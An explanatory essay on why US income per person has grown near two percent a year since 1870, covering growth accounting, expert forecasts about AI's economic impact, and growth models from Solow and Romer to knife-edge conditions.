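# Two percent growth at the technological frontier since the 1870s, and what it says about a future acceleration

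## What has grown at two percent, and how it is measured

For most of recorded history, average incomes barely changed from one century to the next. During the nineteenth century, income per person in western Europe and North America began a sustained rise. In the United States, it has grown at close to 2 percent a year since about 1870. That long-run pace changed surprisingly little through two world wars, the Great Depression, and the arrival of electric power, the car, the computer and the internet. Economists disagree about why, and therefore about what to expect next.

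### The American series

The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the inflation-adjusted value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) put US GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 dollars. That is nearly a 17-fold rise in 144 years.

The yearly growth rate g that produces this rise satisfies (1 + g)^144 = 17. The natural logarithm of 17 is about 2.83, and 2.83 divided by 144 is 0.0197, so g is a little under 2 percent. At 2 percent a quantity doubles every 35 years, so after 140 years it has doubled four times and is 16 times as large, close to the 17-fold rise over 144 years. The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 1 percent a year the $3,000 of 1870 would have become about $12,600 by 2014, and at 3 percent about $212,000.

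Published estimates vary slightly with the dates they cover. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, fitted a trend of 1.95 percent a year to the data from 1870 to 2012. Jones stopped at 2007 to exclude the financial crisis and got 2.03 percent from 1870. The blog Nintil also found 1.95 percent from 1870, but 1.76 percent from 1800.

Growth has been faster in some periods than in others. In Jones's figures, it averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it averaged 2.50 percent in the quarter-century after 1950, 1.82 percent in the two decades after 1973, 2.55 percent in the late 1990s, and 1.72 percent from 2001 to 2007. Formal statistical tests are needed to determine whether differences of this size amount to a real change in the rate.

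The Depression is the one interruption that anybody can see on a chart, and even that slump did not leave the country on a permanently lower path. DBnomics' *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars* includes the government's series for gross national product, which is like GDP but counts the output of a country's residents wherever they earn it. In that series, real output per person fell by 29 percent between 1929 and 1933 but had passed its old peak by 1939. It then overshot during the war and dropped back by 1947. Over the whole period from 1929 to 2024, it grew at an average of just over 2 percent a year.

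Growth has stayed close to two percent a year in the decade since Jones's last data point. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, a World Bank series in 2010 dollars, rises from $55,394 in 2014 to $66,356 in 2024, or 1.8 percent a year, with a dip in the pandemic year of 2020 and a sharp rebound in 2021. Combined with the earlier figures, this gives a rise of about twentyfold since 1870. In the latest quarterly data, from FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, output per person in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8 percent higher than a year earlier. News reports usually quote a higher figure, such as the 3.4 percent that the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) page gives for the same quarter. That figure measures growth in the output of the whole economy, which includes the effect of population growth, and it is one quarter's change scaled up to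 a yearly rate.

### The frontier, productivity and the residual

The United States is used here as a stand-in for the technological frontier, by which Jones means the richest set of countries in any given period. Countries behind the frontier can grow by buying machines and copying methods that already exist elsewhere. Because a frontier country has little left to adopt in this way, its growth gives a rough idea of how fast the best available technology is improving.

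But GDP per person can rise without better technology, when a larger share of people take jobs or when they work longer hours. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, removes those effects. An hour of work can also yield more because the worker has more equipment or schooling, so economists who want to isolate technology try to subtract those contributions too. What remains is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for.

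The subtraction is called growth accounting, and its basic identity is:

growth of output per hour = α × (growth of capital per hour) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour quality) + growth of TFP

Here α is capital's share of total costs, about 0.4 in recent American data. Labour quality, which official statisticians call labour composition, reflects shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce.

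In 2025, for example, output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent and hours worked grew 0.4 percent, so output per hour rose 2.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital per hour rose 2.3 percent, which contributed 0.9 percentage points given capital's share of about 0.4. Better labour composition contributed 0.4 points, and TFP growth contributed 0.8. The three contributions add to 2.1 rather than 2.2 because of rounding.

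The last number reflects more than technology, because statisticians calculate TFP as a residual. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its other components include efficiency gains, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses. It also contains errors in measuring output or inputs. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance", a label still in use.

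How large the residual looks also depends on a bookkeeping choice. Part of the growth in capital is itself a result of better technology, since a new invention makes it worth building new machines. The standard identity credits those machines to capital. Jones prefers to credit them to TFP, and so he rewrites the equation around the ratio of capital to output:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1 − α)) × (H/L) × Z

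Y is output, L hours worked, K capital, H labour adjusted for its quality, and Z is TFP expressed as a multiplier on labour. If capital grows only as fast as output, K/Y stays flat and capital contributes nothing. Output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and this accounting attributes 2.0 points of that to TFP, 0.3 to labour composition and only 0.1 to capital. For 1987–2025, the official method attributes 0.9 points out of 2.0 to TFP. The periods differ, but much of the gap comes from the method, so claims that technology accounts for "80 percent of growth" and for "less than half" may rest on different identities.

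Some technologies affect TFP far beyond the industry that invented them. Economists use the term general-purpose technologies for inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, that change production across most of the economy, keep improving for decades, and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Electric motors, for example, changed nearly every kind of factory, and then the household. American growth still averaged near 2 percent over the long run as these technologies came and went. This is part of what makes the American record odd, since one might expect each of them to cause a burst of growth. Fernald and Jones include among their possible futures a path on which new ideas come in "waves", with good and bad periods as one general-purpose technology gives way to the next.

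### Straight lines and other curves

Economists nearly always plot this record on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from $2,000 to $4,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. If income starts at y₀ and grows at a constant rate g, then after t years it is y₀(1 + g)^t, and its logarithm is log y₀ + t × log(1 + g). Plotted against t, this is a straight line whose slope is set by the growth rate. A rising rate bends the line upward, and a slump followed by full recovery leaves a dent.

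A logarithmic chart can look straight even when the growth rate has changed. Nintil points out that the growth rate of the American population has halved, yet the logarithmic plot of population still looks like a straight line. The same post takes a pure exponential and adds noise, two S-shaped curves, two temporary bumps and a 10 percent increase in the growth rate from 1950 onward, and a plain exponential still fits the result. Over a century and a half, compounding outweighs the other changes. In Jones's two long sub-periods, income grew at 1.76 percent and 2.23 percent a year, rates that double it in about 40 and 31 years respectively. That difference is large for the people living through it but easy to miss on the chart.

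Three shapes of growth often come up in arguments about the future. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year. Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises as the quantity gets larger. In the table, all three start at 100 and initially grow at 2 percent. The hyperbolic curve's growth rate is proportional to its size, so it is 4 percent when the quantity reaches 200. The growth rate at each point is in brackets.

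| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2.0%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2.0%) |
| 10 | 120 (1.7%) | 122 (2%) | 125 (2.5%) |
| 20 | 140 (1.4%) | 149 (2%) | 167 (3.3%) |
| 30 | 160 (1.3%) | 181 (2%) | 250 (5.0%) |
| 40 | 180 (1.1%) | 221 (2%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 198 (1.0%) | 264 (2%) | 5,000 (100%) |

The hyperbolic curve, 100 × 50/(50 − t), goes to infinity as t approaches year 50. No real economy can do that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before then. After ten years the three curves stand at 120, 122 and 125, which are too close to tell apart given ordinary measurement error.

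### Frontier income and world output

People who call growth steady and those who call it accelerating are often looking at different quantities. Income per person at the frontier has grown at a steady rate for a little over a century. Jones finds that it grew 2.06 percent a year in the United States from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16 percent a year from 1950 to 2007. Growth in gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy, sped up over thousands of years.

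Even at the frontier, income growth sped up for centuries before it steadied at about two percent a year. Jones puts average income in western Europe and the United States together at about $590 in the year 1 and $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars, so it took eighteen centuries to double. It grew 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006.

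World output also reflects two factors that frontier income leaves out, one of which is population. If the number of people doubles and each produces as much as before, total output doubles but nobody is richer. In the same western data, population grew 0.28 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, nearly twice as fast as income per person, so most of the increase in output before the industrial era came from population growth. From 1820 to 1900, population growth rose to 1.01 percent a year, and total output grew about 2.3 percent a year.

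World output also grows when countries behind the frontier catch up. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, observe that growth rates vary more the further a country is from the technological frontier; some poor countries stagnate, and others grow faster than any leading economy has for a sustained period. When a large country goes from a tenth of American income per person to a third, world output rises a great deal even though the frontier has not moved. For example, if frontier income per person grows at 2 percent a year, catch-up adds 1 percentage point to growth in the world average, and population grows at 1 percent, then world output grows at about 4 percent. A fall in birth rates or the end of catch-up would slow that growth even if the pace of invention stayed the same.

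### How far to trust the early numbers

The American line joins two series. From 1929 the data come from the official national accounts. For earlier years Jones used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, scaled to match the official figures in 1929. Some of the apparent speed-up after that date comes from the change of source, because Fernald and Jones note that the later accounts use better price indexes and count some intellectual investments as output. Growth before 1929 may have been closer to 2 percent than the recorded 1.76 percent suggests, which would make the line straighter than it looks. Nobody can say with confidence how much closer. According to the notes to the Maddison Project Database, reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900.

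Britain was richer than the United States for much of the nineteenth century, and historians dispute when the United States took the lead. Maddison's original estimates put the change in the early 1900s. In 2003, Marianne Ward and John Devereux argued that the United States was already ahead in the 1870s, and Stephen Broadberry disputed their conclusion the same year. The database now relies on a direct comparison by Pieter Woltjer, who found that American income was 26 percent above British income in 1907–09. Projecting that gap backward puts the two countries level in 1880. If that is right, the United States was still catching up during the first decade of the American series. But catching up should have made early American growth faster, and it was slower than later growth, so this problem probably does not explain why growth looks steady.

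Other rich countries have grown less steadily. War wrecked output in much of western Europe in the 1940s, and those economies then grew well above 2 percent a year for several decades as they rebuilt and adopted American methods. Japan's income per person reached 86 percent of the American level in 1995 but, as Fernald and Jones report, had slipped back to 75 percent by the early 2010s. Only the United States has grown so steadily, and economists chose it as the example partly because it stayed in the lead.

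### Four readings

One view is that about 2 percent is the normal pace of an economy at the frontier, so the sensible forecast is that it will continue. Another treats the period since the industrial revolution as a single growth mode, a long period of roughly constant exponential growth, which a faster mode may replace as industry replaced farming. A third view is that growth accelerated for millennia because larger populations produced more ideas, which in turn supported larger populations. The acceleration stalled when birth rates fell in the richer countries and broke this loop. The most pessimistic view is that one-time gains, such as the spread of schooling and the growing share of workers in research, held the rate up, and that growth will slow as they run out.

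## The view that two percent is the normal pace

### A forecast from 1929

An economist in 1929 with good figures for American GDP per person since 1880 could have predicted its 1987 level with an error of about 5 percent. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) shows this by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of GDP per person from 1880 to 1929 and extending it for 58 years.

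The forecast was 5 percent too high after 58 years, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. In the data Jones had, growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. If growth had picked up by even half a percentage point in 1929, income in 1987 would have been about a third higher than the forecast. The imaginary economist came within 5 percent without knowing about the Depression, the Second World War, antibiotics or the transistor.

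Jones used this result to challenge theories in which a lasting rise in investment, schooling or research permanently raises the growth rate. Americans had made large changes of this kind. The average adult's schooling, for instance, rose from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 in 1986, yet growth did not speed up. Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had had a large, lasting effect on the growth rate, or the effects had almost miraculously cancelled out. People who regard 2 percent as the normal pace of a frontier economy accept the first explanation. Since a century of upheaval did not change the rate, they see little reason to expect that the next few decades will.

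### Technologies that left the rate alone

The same reasoning applies to inventions. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) listed electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors, the internet and the smartphone, and observed that none of them raised the growth rate.

In a later article quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones adds that many of these inventions also automated part of research, through better scientific tools and equipment. Those tools helped inventors without raising the growth rate, which matters because people who expect artificial intelligence to raise growth often argue that it will speed up invention.

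Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist, put the case most bluntly in the Kent Clark Center's poll *AI and Productivity Growth*. The question was whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise growth in income per person in the United States and western Europe over the following two decades. Bloom strongly disagreed that it would, with a confidence of 10. He wrote that GDP growth has slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years is far too short for any big invention to change GDP.

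Of the 39 economists who voted, 17 agreed with the statement, 21 were uncertain, and one disagreed. But those who agreed did not necessarily expect growth to exceed its past pace. John Vickers of Oxford took "increase" to mean relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout was certain that growth would be higher with AI than without it, but not that it would exceed the rates of past decades. On that reading, AI could raise growth substantially and still leave it at 2 percent.

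Jones also uses this to explain why the great inventions did not visibly change the growth rate. Each one runs into diminishing returns, so an economy that had only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon slow down. It needs the next big idea to stay on trend. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses "business as usual" for the scenario in which AI is the next such idea and only keeps growth on trend.

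Suppose, as a made-up example, that a major technology arrives every 30 years. Its contribution to growth climbs steadily from zero to 2 percentage points over its first 30 years, then falls steadily back to zero over the next 30 as firms run out of new uses for it. One technology's contribution is always rising while its predecessor's falls, and the two always add up to 2 points. Ten years after an arrival, for instance, the new technology contributes 0.67 points and the old one 1.33. Growth stays at 2 percent, but if any one of these technologies failed to arrive, growth would fall to zero within 30 years.

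Nintil similarly describes productivity as a series of mines that people open and exhaust. American oil output declined as predicted until shale drilling in effect opened a new mine. Growth is fairly smooth if many technologies arrive at scattered dates, but comes in waves if they arrive in clusters.

In the made-up example, growth is steady only because the technologies arrive at regular intervals and are equal in size. With an arrival every 15 years, growth would be 4 percent, and a single technology twice as large as the others would push growth to 4 percent at its peak. The replacement explanation therefore fits a steady rate after the fact, but on its own it gives no reason why replacements should keep arriving at regular intervals, or why AI should be the same size as electricity. Jones, who has probably done more than anyone to publicise the argument, does not base a forecast on it.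 In the San Francisco talk, Jones called a continued 2 percent trend "the worst case scenario" and expected AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years.

### What forecasters expect

Most economists who make long-run forecasts expect growth to stay close to two percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, discusses a survey of experts on growth to 2100. Their mean forecast for growth in world income per person was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. Even within one standard deviation of the mean, the outcomes vary widely, since over 90 years income would multiply by about 2.4 at the low end and 17 at the high end.

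The 2.1 percent is also a forecast for the world, so it includes catch-up growth in poorer countries. An expert could give that answer while expecting slower growth at the frontier.

The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) asked each expert for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average growth in GDP per person, for the world and its major regions. The organisers wanted the numbers for climate models, which need a path for economic growth to project emissions. Bell curves fitted to the answers of the first 11 experts to reply had means ranging from 0.6 to 4.3 percent a year.

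Davidson points out three weaknesses in the survey. The respondents were not specialists in forecasts of this length, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The organisers showed them growth rates for 1900–2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but told them nothing about the acceleration over earlier millennia or about advanced AI. The organisers also did not ask about outcomes that the experts considered less than 10 percent likely. Every respondent could therefore have believed in a 9 percent chance of explosive growth, which Davidson defines as growth in gross world product above 30 percent a year, though he doubts that any of them did. Still, the experts never gave a probability for such growth, so the tiny one that the survey seems to imply comes from the shape of the bell curve.

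The second weakness is the most serious here. People who have just looked at a century of growth at around 2 percent will tend to forecast around 2 percent, so their forecasts partly repeat the trend they are supposed to confirm. Professional forecasters seem to follow recent experience in much the same way. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* examines projections for six to ten years ahead in 38 economies and reports that forecasters kept lowering them after the global financial crisis.

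Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, recruited a more specialised panel in 2019–20. Its ten members included Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Jones. The organisers scored nine of them on 11 questions with known answers, then combined the forecasts of the six who judged their own uncertainty well (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, *The Social Cost of Carbon*, 2021). The combined forecast gave a 1 percent chance that growth would average more than 4.4 percent a year from 2020 to 2300, and a 1 percent chance that it would average less than −0.6 percent. Scoring well on questions with known answers is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting across three centuries.

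Neither panel had seen current AI systems. The largest recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast American GDP growth given everything they believed, and then under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median overall and rapid-scenario forecasts, in percent a year.

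| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their growth forecasts for that scenario are more revealing, because they do not depend on how fast the economists thought AI would improve. Even assuming machines that outperform people at most tasks, the median economist expected total GDP to grow more slowly in the late 2040s than the 4.06 percent a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. But the population grew faster in the post-war decades than it does now, so growth per person in the rapid scenario could exceed the post-war rate.

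In their written reasons, the economists relied largely on the record of earlier technologies. They cited the decades it took for electrification, cars and personal computers to noticeably raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey (2026), some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

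Other forecasters expect growth below 2.5 percent, even though that figure may look like plain extrapolation. The two official long-run projections that Karger and colleagues use for comparison put GDP growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, found general agreement that growth in world GDP per person will keep slowing in the coming decades. The surveyed economists also expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6 percent to 58.3 percent by 2050, and TFP growth to rise from about 1 percent a year to 1.5. Together, these answers look a lot like the replacement story, in which AI makes up for what the economy loses elsewhere and growth stays roughly where it was.

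It is less clear how much authority this gives the 2 percent view. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less experienced than those invited, though the published results adjust for experience and region. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent. Experts also disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so a median forecast need not reflect a shared theory.

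### The same test from other years

Jones ran the 1929 exercise knowing what growth had followed. A forecaster at another date might have done worse. A short statistical note, *The 2% per capita growth rule*, tests several other dates by fitting trends to American data from 1947 up to 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2007, and extending each one to about 2020. The trend that stopped in 1980 predicted an economy a quarter larger than the real one, and it was already at least 5 percent too high throughout 1990–2007, before the financial crisis. The other trends also missed by material amounts. The author suspects that economists invented the rule around 1990, and that the economy "returns to trend" partly because they draw the trend through the latest data.

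Averaging growth over a longer period improves forecasts, though not reliably. According to the growth rates that Jones published in 2015, a forecaster in 1950 who projected the previous half-century's average of 2.06 percent would have put 2007 income only about 5 percent too low. A forecaster in 1973 who projected the post-war average of 2.5 percent, which would also have seemed sensible at the time, would have put it about a fifth too high.

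The 1929 forecast looks worse in these newer figures, which show faster growth after 1929 than before. Projecting the pre-1929 rate forward to 2007 gives an income about 30 percent too low. Some of that gap comes from better measurement after 1929, so the true error is probably smaller, but the famous 5 percent figure depends on the data available in 1995.

Whether growth looks steady also depends on the country. Jones compared growth in 1950–87 with growth in 1900–29 for 14 other rich economies and found that six, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, grew significantly faster in the later period. War had badly damaged five of the six, and their recovery explains much of the difference.

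Still, the large misses in the American forecasts come from fairly small errors in the growth rate. A forecast that is a quarter too high after 40 years overstates yearly growth by a little over half a point, and the 1973 and revised 1929 forecasts get the yearly rate wrong by about the same amount. These misses are evidence against the view that income always returns to one particular line, but much weaker evidence against the looser claim that frontier growth stays near 2 percent.

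### Projecting a rate without knowing its cause

A forecaster can use the 2 percent rate without knowing what causes it, but a steady rate may come from something that cannot last. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, gives the example of an economy that invests a larger share of its income every year. Income per person can grow at a constant rate for as long as the share keeps rising, and on a logarithmic chart this looks like a straight line, as if the economy had settled. But the share cannot exceed 100 percent, and once it stops rising, growth falls to a lower rate. A forecaster could not have predicted this slowdown from the straight line alone. Jones argues that rising schooling and a growing share of workers in research have kept American growth steady in the same way.

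Because the cause of the steady growth is unknown, growth could also speed up unexpectedly. Davidson describes an "ignorance story", in which a forecaster distrusts every theory of growth and notes only that the growth rate has risen a great deal over history. To that forecaster, 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another rise. Davidson would still give the recent trend more weight in near-term forecasts, because its data are newer and better, and less in long-term ones.

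Two percent seems hard to improve on as a growth forecast for the next decade or so, though the errors of past extrapolations suggest a margin of perhaps half a point either way. A forecast for 2100 needs an explanation of why the rate has been constant, as well as a long run of data.

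## Why growth theory expects a constant rate

In the 1950s, economists began to treat constant exponential growth as the normal case, before they had a theory of where new technology comes from. The standard models since then can all produce a constant rate, but most do so because the modeller assumed one, either explicitly or by giving a parameter the exact value needed to produce it.

### Kaldor's facts

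In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six regularities that a theory of growth should explain. As Jones and Romer restate them, output per worker and capital per worker both grow at a sustained rate. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of national income that go to capital and labour are all stable. Growth rates also differ a good deal among fast-growing countries.

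The first five are linked by arithmetic. If output per worker grows at 2 percent and the ratio of capital to output is stable, capital per worker must also grow at 2 percent. Capital's share of income is the return on capital times the ratio of capital to output, so if both are stable, the share is too. For instance, if capital is worth two and a half years of output and earns a 12 percent return, its share of income is 30 percent.

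Kaldor was describing the twentieth century. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that, over longer periods, constant exponential growth looks like "a recent historical anomaly". Jones and Romer's list, drawn up half a century after Kaldor's, includes growth that has accelerated for thousands of years. Kaldor's facts became a standard that growth models had to meet, so the constant growth rate in those models is not independent evidence that economies grow at a constant rate.

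### Solow's steady state

Economists explain Kaldor's first five facts with a model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan had each published in 1956, five years before the list. It starts from a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output:

Y = K^α × (AL)^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital and L is the number of workers. The exponent α is capital's share of income, which is constant in this form, known as Cobb–Douglas. A is the level of technology, and it multiplies labour, so doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce.

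The model takes two growth rates as given: the number of workers grows at rate n, and technology grows at rate g. People save and invest a fixed share s of output, and a fraction w of the capital stock wears out each year. So capital changes by

dK/dt = sY − wK

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, s(Y/K) − w. The production function makes the growth rate of output a weighted average:

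growth of Y = α × (growth of K) + (1 − α) × (g + n)

If capital is growing faster than g + n, output grows more slowly than capital, because output's growth rate is an average of capital's growth rate and g + n. Y/K therefore falls, which slows capital's growth. If capital is growing more slowly than g + n, Y/K rises and capital's growth speeds up. Either way, capital ends up growing at g + n, and so does output. Since the number of workers grows at n, output per worker grows at g.

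In a steady state, or balanced growth path, output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. The ratio of capital to output is then s/(g + n + w), where s is the saving rate, g is the growth rate of technology, n is the growth rate of the workforce and w is the rate at which capital wears out. With s at 20 percent, g at 2 percent, n at 1 percent and w at 5 percent, the ratio is 0.20/0.08, or 2.5.

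If saving rises permanently to 24 percent, capital's growth rate jumps from 3 to 4.6 percent. With α at 0.4, growth in output per worker rises from 2 percent to about 2.6. But Y/K then starts to fall and the extra growth fades, with about half of the adjustment complete after 14 years. Eventually the capital–output ratio settles at 3, income is about 13 percent higher than it would have been without the extra saving, and growth returns to 2 percent.

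Solow's model explains why a rise in investment need not change the long-run growth rate, and why an economy that has lost capital in a war grows fast only for a while. It does not explain why the long-run rate is 2 percent, or why it is constant. Long-run growth per worker equals g, the rate of technological progress, which the modeller chooses. If Solow had assumed that technology speeds up, the model would have produced accelerating growth.

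Forecasters still rely on the same assumption. Davidson looked at the models that economists use to project world output to 2100, including those behind climate forecasts. Most of them assume that technology advances at a constant exponential rate and take the size of the workforce from outside projections, often the United Nations'. When such a model forecasts steady growth in income per person, that result follows from its assumptions.

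### What Uzawa's theorem requires

In the equation above, technology multiplies labour but not capital. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that technical progress can always be written this way if doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and if output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates. Such progress is called labour-augmenting, because it acts as if each worker were gradually turning into several workers.

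This is because capital, unlike labour, is made from output. On a balanced path output and capital grow together, say at 3 percent a year. If the workforce grows at 1 percent, technology has to make labour 2 percent more effective each year for it to keep up. If each machine also became 1 percent more effective every year, effective capital would grow at 4 percent, faster than output or effective labour. Where machines and workers are poor substitutes, the extra machine power would be worth less and less, and capital's share of income would shrink, whereas Kaldor found it roughly constant.

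The exception is the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which any improvement in machines is mathematically equivalent to some improvement in labour, so the theorem rules nothing out. But Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that capital and labour substitute for each other no more easily than Cobb–Douglas implies, and perhaps less easily. If they substitute less easily, the theorem does impose a restriction.

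The assumption that technology augments labour rather than capital is odd, because a new aeroplane or computer is a better machine, and computers have improved by enormous factors. Trammell and Korinek relay Daron Acemoglu's argument for why technology might favour labour anyway. Labour does not accumulate as capital does, so it is usually the bottleneck, and inventions that relieve a bottleneck are the most profitable. This argument gives no particular reason for the pace of progress to be 2 percent.

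### How ideas produce ideas

To explain g, a model needs an account of how people make technology. The usual device is an ideas production function, which links the flow of new ideas to the number of researchers and the ideas they already have:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, which stays fixed for now, and δ measures how productive they are. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. Earlier discoveries can make new ones easier, as when a researcher uses a microscope somebody else invented, or harder, because the easiest ideas have already been found. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel, and researchers add the same absolute amount to the stock each year, however large it already is.

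Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δLA^(φ − 1). If L is constant, this rate falls as A grows when φ − 1 is negative, stays the same when it is zero, and rises when it is positive. If A starts at 1 and δL is 0.02, growth begins at 2 percent whatever φ is.

If φ is exactly 1, then A drops out of the growth rate. Technology grows at 2 percent for ever, and A = e^(0.02t).

If φ is 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + 0.01t)². Doubling the stock of ideas raises the yearly addition by only 41 percent, but that addition would have to double to keep the growth rate constant. The growth rate halves by year 100 and continues to fall towards zero, though technology never stops rising.

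If φ is 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)². Each advance speeds up later progress by more than enough to keep the growth rate constant, so the growth rate doubles by year 50 and technology reaches infinity at year 100. The table gives the level of technology, with its growth rate at that moment in brackets.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (2.0%) | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (2.0%) |
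| 25 | 1.56 (1.6%) | 1.65 (2%) | 1.78 (2.7%) |
| 50 | 2.25 (1.3%) | 2.72 (2%) | 4.00 (4.0%) |
| 75 | 3.06 (1.1%) | 4.48 (2%) | 16.0 (8.0%) |
| 100 | 4.00 (1.0%) | 7.39 (2%) | infinite |

### Romer's model and the exact-parameter objection

Paul Romer's 1990 model sets φ at 1, but its main contribution was to the economics of ideas. Ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use one at the same time. Jones and Romer give the example of a carpenter who makes a right angle with a triangle whose sides are three, four and five units long. Every carpenter in the world can use that trick at once, while a tape measure can only be on one building site at a time.

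Because designs are non-rival, a second set of factories and workers can use the same designs as the first, so doubling the factories and workers doubles output. Doubling the designs as well more than doubles it. Non-rivalry also means that an inventor who had to sell at the cost of production would never recover the cost of inventing. Firms in Romer's model therefore do research because a new design gives them some monopoly power, and their pursuit of profit produces growth.

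But the growth rate in this model is δL, so a country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Charles Jones used the 1929 forecasting exercise to test predictions like this, and they did badly. Many theorists responded by setting φ below 1 and assuming that a growing number of researchers sustains the growth rate.

The other complaint is about φ. Davidson, following a line of criticism that Jones did much to develop, asks why the helpful and harmful effects of past discoveries should net out at exactly 1. The two effects have little to do with each other, since the helpful one depends on how useful old knowledge is to a researcher and the harmful one on how many easy discoveries there were to begin with. Economists call the requirement that a value be exact in this way a knife-edge condition.

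Models without research have the same problem. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, each worker's productivity rises with capital per worker raised to a power γ. When γ is exactly 1, the production function simplifies to Y = AK, where A is a constant. Capital then has no diminishing returns, so the economy can grow steadily through investment alone. If γ is slightly below 1, growth dies away, and if it is slightly above 1, growth explodes. Setting γ to 1 also removes labour from the equation, so hiring more workers adds nothing to output, which Davidson reasonably finds absurd. Robert Lucas's 1988 model uses people's skills in place of capital. For steady growth in that model, someone who knows twice as much must learn exactly twice as fast.

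Solow was equally critical of these models. Writing in 1994 about the version based on capital, he said that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. Dalgaard and Kreiner think that neither the knife-edge criticism nor the evidence justifies abandoning the original innovation-based models or accepting the forecast of stagnation that tends to replace them.

### Growiec's proof

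Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models can produce constant exponential growth only if they include a knife-edge condition. His 2010 paper, *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extended the result to any smooth growth pattern that the modeller specifies in advance.

Much of the argument depends on the definition of "knife-edge". A condition is knife-edge if every parameter value that satisfies it has values arbitrarily close to it that do not. For example, "φ = 1" is knife-edge, but "φ lies between 0.5 and 1.5" is not.

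To prove this, we can write the model as a set of equations that must equal zero, and suppose that a path of steady 2 percent growth satisfies them. If we add a constant to one equation, however tiny, the same path no longer satisfies it. So every model that yields the chosen path has others arbitrarily close to it that do not. A companion theorem shows how differently these nearby models can behave. If we start with a model of unlimited growth and add to its growth equation a small term whose size increases with the square of output, output reaches infinity in finite time when the term is positive, and growth eventually stops when it is negative.

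This theorem applies equally to linear growth, S-shaped curves and steady deceleration, so it gives no special reason to doubt exponential growth or to prefer another exact curve. The version with growing research effort also requires the population to grow exactly in proportion to its size. Solow doubted that too, because birth rates probably depend on how large the population already is.

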